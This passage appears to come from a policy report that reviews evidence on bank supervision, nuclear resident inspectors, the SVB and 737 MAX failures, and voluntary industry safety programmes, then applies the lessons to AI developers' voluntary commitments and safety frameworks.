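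Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, also found that supervision significantly reduced risk. Their 2021 draft used the same geographic variation and two other sources of variation in supervision hours. First, a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more. Second, small, simple, healthy banks need an examination only every second year, so their hours follow a schedule largely unrelated to their current condition. For each outcome, the table shows the estimates from all the sources of variation the researchers could use.

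| Outcome in the following year | Usual probability | Estimated change if hours double |
|---|---|---|
| Severe stress (failure or a failing rating) | 5.3% | −2.3 percentage points |
| Failure | 0.5% | about −1 point |
| Very low return on assets (the worst tenth of results) | about 10% | −2 points |

The figure for failure can't be literally true, because a probability of 0.5% can't fall by a whole percentage point. The researchers estimated the effect of a small increase in hours, so their results are better evidence that more hours reduce risk than of how much doubling them would reduce it. When the researchers didn't account for how supervisors choose where to spend their time, the estimated effect on severe stress was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

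Extra supervisory hours had almost no effect on banks with the best rating, but doubling the hours cut the probability of severe stress by about 8 percentage points at banks rated 3 or worse. Extra hours also affected very bad results more than average ones. This is encouraging for AI, where governments mostly want to prevent extreme outcomes, although a bank's bad year is far more ordinary than a catastrophe.

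Eisenbach and colleagues also made a rough calculation of costs and benefits. Increasing the Federal Reserve's supervisory budget by 1% would cost $16 million and reduce the average probability of failure by 0.012 percentage points. A bankruptcy costs about 12% of a bank's assets, and the supervised banks had assets of $19 trillion, so the annual benefit would be:

0.00012 × 0.12 × $19 trillion ≈ $270 million

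The cost rises to $47 million if two other bank regulators, on which the Federal Reserve relies, also get 1% more. Only one of the banks ranked among the largest in their district failed during the study, so the estimate for failure rests mostly on smaller banks. Applying it to all $19 trillion assumes that supervision works as well at the largest banks.

That assumption matters for AI too. The Hirtle study dropped the very largest banks because there were no comparable banks to match them with. Eisenbach and colleagues included them, but got similar results when they left out every bank with more than $50 billion in assets, so their findings don't depend on the largest banks. These studies therefore provide the least evidence about the banks that frontier developers most resemble. For planning, it is still useful to know that a bank 10% larger than another needed only about 6% more supervisory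 hours for the same level of risk, so a large firm isn't necessarily too big to supervise.

Supervisors also need to be in place before trouble starts. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half after the 2007–09 financial crisis, but not fast enough to keep up with the work. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the Fed had had its 2014 staffing in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and the years just after it.

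### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and stations inspectors permanently at each site. In the early 1970s, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a report by the federal audit office now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The NRC traces its resident inspectors to a trial in 1974 and launched the full programme in 1978.

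Each plant has at least two resident inspectors. In December 2022, the NRC had about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed problems it recorded itself. Employees can bring them safety concerns, and the inspectors make the first assessment when something goes wrong. Because they work at the plant, the company can't prepare for them as it could for a yearly inspection.

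Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things as the company does. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships, and moves them after seven years at most. But moving inspectors also means losing their knowledge of a particular plant. A 1997 NRC paper on this trade-off found that residents had less experience on average than in the past, and that the rate at which they left the programme had risen in each of the previous four years.

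Unlike the early findings of bank supervisors, the resident inspectors' assessments appear in public quarterly reports, so newspapers and neighbours can see whether a plant has a recurring problem. But the assessments aren't objective. GAO points out that NRC staff have to use professional judgement to decide whether a concern is a violation and how serious it is.

#### The violations that inspectors miss

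Nobody has measured the effect of resident inspectors as well as economists have measured that of bank supervision. Every operating plant has resident inspectors, so researchers can't compare plants with and without them. They have instead studied how much inspectors find. GAO reported that NRC inspectors found 12,170 violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, but this total depends on both how often plants broke the rules and how often inspectors noticed.

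Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to separate how often violations occur from how often inspectors detect them. If one inspector finds six violations at a plant and another finds three in similar conditions, the second probably notices half as many as the first. But the first might be noticing all the violations or only half of them, and the inspection records alone can't show which. Feinstein modelled violations and detection together, allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, and studied how detection varied among inspectors. He also examined how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the NRC's term for its most significant safety events.

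The method requires assumptions about how unobserved factors are distributed. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, call Feinstein's assumptions rather arbitrary because economic theory doesn't support them. A supervisor can learn more directly by having two teams check the same thing separately and comparing their findings.

Bizet and colleagues studied France, where one company owns all 19 nuclear sites. Each site has a local commission of elected officials, environmental groups, union members and other citizens. The commissions meet the plant's managers, inform the public and sometimes hire experts, but they can't punish anyone. Their budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. The researchers studied budget changes caused by errors in local governments' revenue forecasts, because those changes are unrelated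 to the plant's safety.

Plants have to report safety incidents to the national regulator. To distinguish changes in honesty from changes in safety, the researchers also looked at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers can't hide because electricity production drops, and at how reliably the plants ran. An extra €2,000 for a commission raised compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, but the researchers found no significant improvement in how much care plants took with safety.

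The evidence from the French commissions shows that outside attention can make a company more open about incidents without making it more careful. It doesn't show that resident inspectors fail to improve safety, because the commissions are much weaker than resident inspectors.

#### The American cuts of 2026

The NRC is reducing its inspections. It approved changes in March 2026 that cut routine inspection hours by 38% when combined with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security. The programme required about 2,165 hours per site each year when it began in 2000, according to a commissioner's vote on the changes. Each plant will keep two resident inspectors, but regional teams will visit less, and the NRC will record fewer minor findings. In *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency argues that plants have become safer and that some kinds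 of inspection take many hours and find very little.

The NRC can't tell from its count of findings whether inspections that find little are a waste of time or the reason there is little to find. An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*) that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. The employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident, partly because the industry, which has its own safety body, takes safety seriously. The NRC could have partly answered this question by first cutting hours at randomly chosen plants, but it changed the whole programme at once.

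### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without action

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. In the bank studies, the largest banks in a district received extra attention and took less risk, and Silicon Valley Bank was by then one of the largest in the San Francisco district.

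One failure is weak evidence about supervision in general. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that a bad outcome alone reveals almost nothing, since a prudent bank with good supervisors can still fail through bad luck. In this case we have more evidence, because Vice Chair Michael Barr led an internal review of the Federal Reserve's supervisory files and published it in April 2023.

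The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also harshly criticised supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had criticised how it managed its cash and how its board oversaw risk. In 2020 and 2021 they noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rates, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. The bank failed before they had finished lowering the relevant rating. They also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, one of the milder forms of enforcement, but never completed it.

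The bank's assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and the Federal Reserve was slow to move it to the more demanding team that handles larger banks. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The supervisors had access to the bank and legal powers over it, and they had found many of the problems, but they did not act with urgency. More supervisory hours would have achieved little if they had only added to the 31 existing findings.

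Nuclear regulators have also left known problems unresolved. At the end of 1986 the NRC had a backlog of 163 safety issues that affected more than one plant, and GAO reported that 32 of them posed a significant risk to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, reviewed the troubling events at American plants in 2010 and concluded that owners, and often the NRC itself, had tolerated known safety problems.

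### The 737 MAX: checks left to the manufacturer

At Boeing, the regulator's difficulty began earlier, because the regulator's engineers didn't know enough about the aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had made it considerably more powerful during development.

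The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but American law lets it delegate much of the work. Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, made many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. Delegation helps because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough people to repeat all their work. It also makes the regulator depend on what those engineers choose to pass on.

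The House Transportation Committee investigated the crashes and found, in its final report of September 2020, that FAA staff had approved parts of the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he considered this catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure.

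After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation, giving the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and forbidding companies to interfere with them.

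Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that nuclear plants' inspections of themselves had also overlooked safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The NRC is nevertheless handing over one of its checks, the drills in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. By 2028 the plants will run these drills while NRC staff observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Watching a drill is better than reading a report about it, but whoever designs the drill can leave out the attacks that the plant is least ready for.

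### What an AI supervisor would need

An AI developer knows its own models far better than any government does, so a supervisor will have to rely partly on the developer's tests and staff. To avoid the FAA's position, the supervisor needs enough experts of its own to repeat some tests and notice when a result is missing. Those experts would need to see failed tests and internal disagreements as well as the finished safety report. They would also have to follow a model through development, since the released version may differ from the one the developer first described.

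Experts are hard to keep. A commissioner told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, and that many of those who left were senior specialists, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. An AI supervisor would find it even harder to keep experts, because the developers it supervises would be trying to hire them.

A supervisor with expertise but no legal power depends on developers' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute is in this position, as are outside evaluators whom a developer invites to work inside the company. They may find a serious problem, but they can't make the developer fix it or delay a release. California, by contrast, can sue developers but has no inspectors.

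The EU's AI Office has staff and legal powers, so on paper it can escalate. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could too, but they had to build a case for each further step and needed no justification for doing nothing. A legislature could reverse this for AI developers by setting a deadline for resolving each serious finding, after which a restriction, such as a ban on releasing the affected model, would apply automatically. An official could still extend the deadline, but would have to give signed, written reasons.

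## What voluntary programmes and guidance did in other industries

A government with no budget for inspectors and no statute for penalties can still ask companies for promises or advise them on how to work safely. The best test of promises comes from the chemical industry. In the 1990s about a third of American chemical plants belonged to companies in a large voluntary programme, but all of the plants, whether or not they were in the programme, had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government every year.

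### Why a company would keep a promise that no law enforces

A company that breaks a promise can lose customers if they find out. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified under international management standards. The firms still chose how fully to follow the standard, depending on what their customers wanted, whether they checked, and how they were likely to respond to a failure.

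Companies also make promises in order to avoid regulation or get gentler treatment from an existing regulator. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe Mexico's Clean Industry Program, which lets certified companies delay inspections and possible fines. They add that regulators in Japan and Europe can get companies to join voluntary programmes by threatening stricter rules. Much of the pressure to join these programmes therefore comes from the state.

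An accident at one company can also hurt its rivals. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls in the United States found that most people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a reputation that companies share in this way as a commons, which every company uses and any company can spoil. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

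When an accident at one company hurts the whole industry, the companies together have a strong reason to improve safety, but each has only a weak reason to act alone. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and an accident at any of them costs each of the ten $100 million in lost sales and new regulation. A safety measure costs a company $30 million and cuts its chance of an accident by ten percentage points. On average, the measure saves that company 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, which is less than it costs, but saves the ten companies together $100 million. All ten would gain if everyone adopted the measure, but each would gain even more if only the other nine did.

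A company with a famous name might lose $400 million from any accident in the industry, so it would adopt the measure whatever the others did and have good reason to push them to follow. Consistent with this, King and Lenox found that the chemical companies that joined the voluntary programme were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't. They also polluted more than other companies in the same line of business. Heavy polluters have the most to learn from their peers, but they also have the most use for membership as a defence, because after an accident they can say they were following accepted practice.

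Researchers disagreed about what a programme without penalties would achieve. Some expected companies to improve because their peers would embarrass poor performers, spread better habits and share technical knowledge. Others expected companies to formally adopt the programme and do little else.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required every member company to take part. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

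The codes specified procedures for companies to have but not results to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for this reason.

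King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and found no benefit from membership. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. Member companies improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared companies only with their own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990.

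The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report great progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, the programme contributed to the non-members' improvement, but a comparison of the two groups would count that improvement against it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

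Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with the selection effect by using instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not themselves change pollution at the plant being studied. One was the situation of the company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, including a plant in Louisiana that is under no such pressure.

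Among 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

That figure is uncertain for two reasons. The instrument works only if a clean-up at one plant doesn't spread to the company's others, and OSHA's inspections did have spillover effects of this kind on injuries. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. We can be fairly confident that Responsible Care didn't reduce its members' pollution in this period, but much less confident that it increased it.

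### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership reduced them by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%.

Their presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, contains the figures needed to judge this estimate.

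| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants per year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, as recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, as recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, as modelled with Responsible Care | 1.32 |
| Members, as modelled without Responsible Care | 4.31 |

Member plants had more accidents than non-member plants. The estimated benefit implies that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. Members ran more hazardous plants, but a gap that large is hard to believe, and the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30% of the rate members would otherwise have had. This figure is more believable, although matching can't account for differences the researchers didn't measure. Even this smaller effect would have saved about $180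 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents are expensive for the company that has them, and managers can often prevent them by paying attention. Responsible Care made each chief executive sign a safety report and face other chief executives at quarterly regional meetings. Workers had their own reasons to make the changes. Cutting pollution usually meant buying new equipment, and the law didn't limit many of the chemicals, so a company gained little from spending the money.

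The effect on accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. They think the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that other companies caught up. OSHA's binding 1992 standard on the safety of chemical processes may have made non-members do much of what members had promised.

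#### Adding an outside check

The association eventually changed the programme. After researchers criticised it, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to have an independent body certify its management system and to renew the certificate every three years.

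Certification seems to have helped reduce pollution, but it did not noticeably reduce accidents. Li and colleagues cite Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) as evidence that, after certification, members cut their pollution relative to non-members by more than they had raised it earlier. The published version of Li and colleagues' own study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement. But we would also expect an outside check to matter most where companies gain least from keeping the promise, which in this industry meant pollution.

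### The 33/50 programme

Governments run voluntary programmes too. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that joined chose their own targets, and the EPA had no penalty for missing them. National releases reached the 50% target a year early. However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so they include any made in the three years before the programme began.

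Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused. According to Li and colleagues, Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) concluded that the programme had reduced pollution, and several later studies agreed. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007 and 2012) found that it had not. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) weighted the chemicals by their danger to health and found that participants in several key industries had not cut their emissions more than other companies had.

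Estimates of the 33/50 programme's effect depend heavily on what participants would have done anyway. Suppose the companies that joined were already cutting their releases by 10% a year, and the others by 4%. If both groups carried on at those rates, participants' annual cuts would be six percentage points larger even if the programme had no effect. A researcher who ignored the earlier trend would credit the programme with all six points, while one who allowed for it would find no effect. Estimates also depend on which chemicals and industries are studied. Economists with good data on hundreds of companies can't agree that the programme worked, so it can't be a model for AI policy.

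### INPO, where poor marks had consequences

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other companies' plants, to examine and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer has used them in setting premiums. A bad grade therefore raises a company's insurance costs and embarrasses its chief executive in front of their peers.

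INPO could also turn to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that it had twice sent the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO in 1994, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because INPO had no legal power itself but could rely on its members' fear of the NRC.

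The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. All the nuclear operators joined, so there were no American plants outside it to compare with. The NRC also began stationing inspectors permanently at plants in the late 1970s and changed many of its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from INPO and how much from the NRC. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly to avoid the lack of a comparison group, since in other industries with few companies almost all of them usually join such a programme at once. A programme for frontier AI developers would have the same problem.

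Many nuclear operators also lost little by showing each other their mistakes, because they were regulated utilities that did not compete for customers. AI developers compete for customers, researchers and investors, and sharing the details of a safety failure may reveal how a company builds its models.

### When companies that promise to police themselves do so

INPO's history suggests that self-regulation depends on an official regulator. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested this idea at many more sites, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The EPA offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations, and some facilities committed to doing so.

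Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties. A company that signs up to remove a threat has got what it wanted as soon as it signs, whereas steady inspection continues afterwards. When competitors are inspected too, a company that keeps its promise is less likely to be undercut by one that doesn't.

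Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This is a problem for governments because these facilities most need to change their conduct. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement backed by penalties. The EPA didn't choose at random which facilities to watch or threaten, so some of the differences may reflect the kinds of facility it chose.

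### Advice, letters and published codes

Guidance can help a company that wants to comply but doesn't know how, but it gives little incentive to one that knows what the rule requires and would rather not pay to comply. Evidence on how often guidance changes behaviour is limited, and most of it comes from settings very different from AI.

#### Advisory visits

OSHA funds free, confidential advisory visits to small firms, separate from its inspections. The consultants issue no citations or fines, but the employer must agree to correct any serious hazard they find. Simply comparing firms that had a visit with firms that didn't would not isolate the effect of the visits, because employers who ask for advice probably already care more about safety.

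A trial in Ontario avoided this problem by randomly assigning manufacturing firms with poor injury records to advice from a safety association, government inspections, or neither (Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2012). Later injury claims did not differ significantly between the groups. Because neither advice nor inspection had a detectable effect, the trial is not evidence that advice can replace inspection. Its result also conflicts with that of the Californian lottery, in which inspected workplaces had fewer injuries. This may be because the Californian study looked at actual inspections, whereas the Ontario trial compared firms by the programme they were assigned to, which may change little if visits are brief or some firms never get them.

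The OSHA lotteries can't settle the question, because each visit combined advice with the prospect of a penalty.

#### Letters

Tax authorities have tested letters far more thoroughly than safety regulators have, because they can write to thousands of firms and see how much tax each one pays. For *No Taxation without Information* (2015), the economist Dina Pomeranz ran an experiment with Chile's tax authority covering more than 400,000 firms. About a quarter, chosen at random, received a letter warning of closer scrutiny, and they paid more value-added tax afterwards. Letters that appealed to firms' sense of duty had no clear effect, though fewer firms received them.

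The letters that worked were a form of enforcement because they changed what firms expected the authority to do. Firms wouldn't believe the same letter for long if it came from a regulator without inspectors or penalties. Safety failures are also harder to correct than tax payments, which a firm can raise within a month. In their review of corporate crime, Simpson and colleagues found no significant average effect for warning letters and other mild measures.

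#### Codes

A regulator usually issues a code to the whole industry at once, which leaves no comparison group. Responsible Care comes closest to a test, because its codes gave detailed management advice and only some companies had to adopt them. Members didn't pollute less, although the codes may have helped to prevent accidents. But a trade association wrote those codes, and a regulator's code has more force if courts or inspectors treat it as the normal way to meet a legal duty.

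A regulator could test its guidance cheaply by offering advisory visits to randomly chosen companies first and to the rest a year later, then checking whether they all comply with the same duty. Because there are only a few AI developers, their regulator would have to randomise within companies, by duty or by model.

### The case for voluntary schemes

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that companies can act faster than a legislature, know more about the technology than officials do, and will admit problems to one another that they would hide from a regulator who could punish them. The chemical industry's record gives some support to each argument.

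At first, the chemical industry moved faster than the regulator. It launched an emergency-response programme in 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, and Responsible Care in 1989. OSHA didn't issue its standard for chemical processes until 1992. But the industry was much slower to add anything that would expose members who broke their promises. It approved outside certification in 2002, made it compulsory from 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007, just over 23 years after Bhopal, to finish the first round.

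A stronger argument for voluntary programmes is that companies understand the risks better than regulators do. A national commission relied on it after the BP oil spill of 2010, when it recommended that oil and gas companies set up a body modelled on Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that at that time nobody had shown that Responsible Care, or any similar programme, reduced accidents. Their own results suggest that the companies' knowledge helped prevent accidents. The companies also understood pollution well, but that knowledge didn't lead them to cut it, because cutting it cost more than they gained. An industry that knows best how to meet a standard may therefore still choose one that is too weak.

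Responsible Care required members to make their environmental and safety policies public, but members were not open with the public. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about these policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and 17% of those (about 19 plants) answered every question. The group tried again in 1998, after the association had introduced reviews by other companies, and only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

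INPO had more success, but it kept its findings inside the industry, which is why its members let experts from other companies examine their plants. The EPA got companies to report their own violations by reducing the penalty. Both arrangements reveal problems that a company might otherwise have hidden. But the public can't judge a plant by a grade it never sees, and a regulator that forgives too much gives companies less reason to avoid violations. Legislators could limit these drawbacks by protecting a report only if it is prompt and complete and the company then fixes the problem.

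### Conditions under which voluntary schemes worked

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, lists three features that effective programmes share. Campaign groups or the threat of regulation put outside pressure on members. Someone impartial, often a third party, checks compliance. Members have a forum for revising the rules. INPO had all three, while early Responsible Care had plenty of meetings but no impartial checks.

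Pressure matters most for the minority of companies that would otherwise free-ride on the rest. An Australian study of Responsible Care, the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, argues that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on someone forcing the free riders to comply too. Otherwise, a careful company that sees a rival save money by cutting corners may start to do the same. If there are only a few large companies, some may still take precautions without being forced, because each would suffer so much if the scheme collapsed and strict regulation followed. This holds only while strict regulation is a real prospect.

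Companies are also more likely to keep a voluntary commitment if doing so benefits them, or at least costs them little. This fits Responsible Care's record, which was better on accidents than on pollution. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to stop a model from leaking customers' data, but much weaker ones to delay a profitable release because of a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Voluntary commitments are therefore likely to be least reliable for the risks that worry governments most.

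A trade association may also not be legally free to punish its members. King and Lenox note that American competition law often restricts penalties that companies agree to impose on one another, since rivals could use them to keep competitors out of a market. A voluntary body for AI developers would need someone outside the industry who could act on its findings, as INPO had in the NRC. Legislators could require the body to report any serious problem that a member failed to fix by a set deadline, so that it didn't have to choose between protecting its members and informing the regulator.

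## What AI developers did under voluntary commitments

AI developers made their first large set of promises to a government in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its owner's safeguards. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

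### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%).

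| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
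| Protect model weights | 17% |

The 17% comes from the paper's summary, which counts 11 companies with a score of zero. The detailed results give 23% because Palantir, one of those 11, has full marks there. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

That average overstates what the companies did. Many of them made no audio or image models, so they automatically got full credit on the commitment to mark such content. Without that commitment, the average would fall to about 47%. Some other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which any company does when it advertises a product. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on safety, because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

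#### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but kept its methods secret to avoid helping thieves would have scored zero on weight security.

The method could also be too generous, because the researchers gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

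Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements before discussing the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so small differences between companies mean little.

#### What the companies would have done anyway

The study also doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the commitments. The researchers searched for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for actions it took before making the commitments.

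The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups made essentially the same promises, so the promises can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. To find out what the commitments changed, researchers would need to score both signatories and companies that never signed, before and after July 2023.

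### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a more specific set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

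Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the other eight in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of them, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published nothing similar, while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still urged Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework.

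The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. The earliest frameworks came before the commitments, in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the French summit, and they are unlikely to have chosen the same month by chance. Journalists and campaigners can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to produce a particular document by a particular date.

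The contents of the frameworks were less impressive. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall can't be due to the difficulty of the science.

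Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. They described intolerable risks with unmeasurable words like "severe". An outsider would struggle to tell when a company had broken a promise worded this way. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A company's score depends heavily on the standard used. Wang and colleagues, who gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, scored Anthropic at 80%, while Stelling and colleagues, who compared it with industries that have had decades of practice, scored it at 34%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored only what the documents promised, and a company may do more or less than that.

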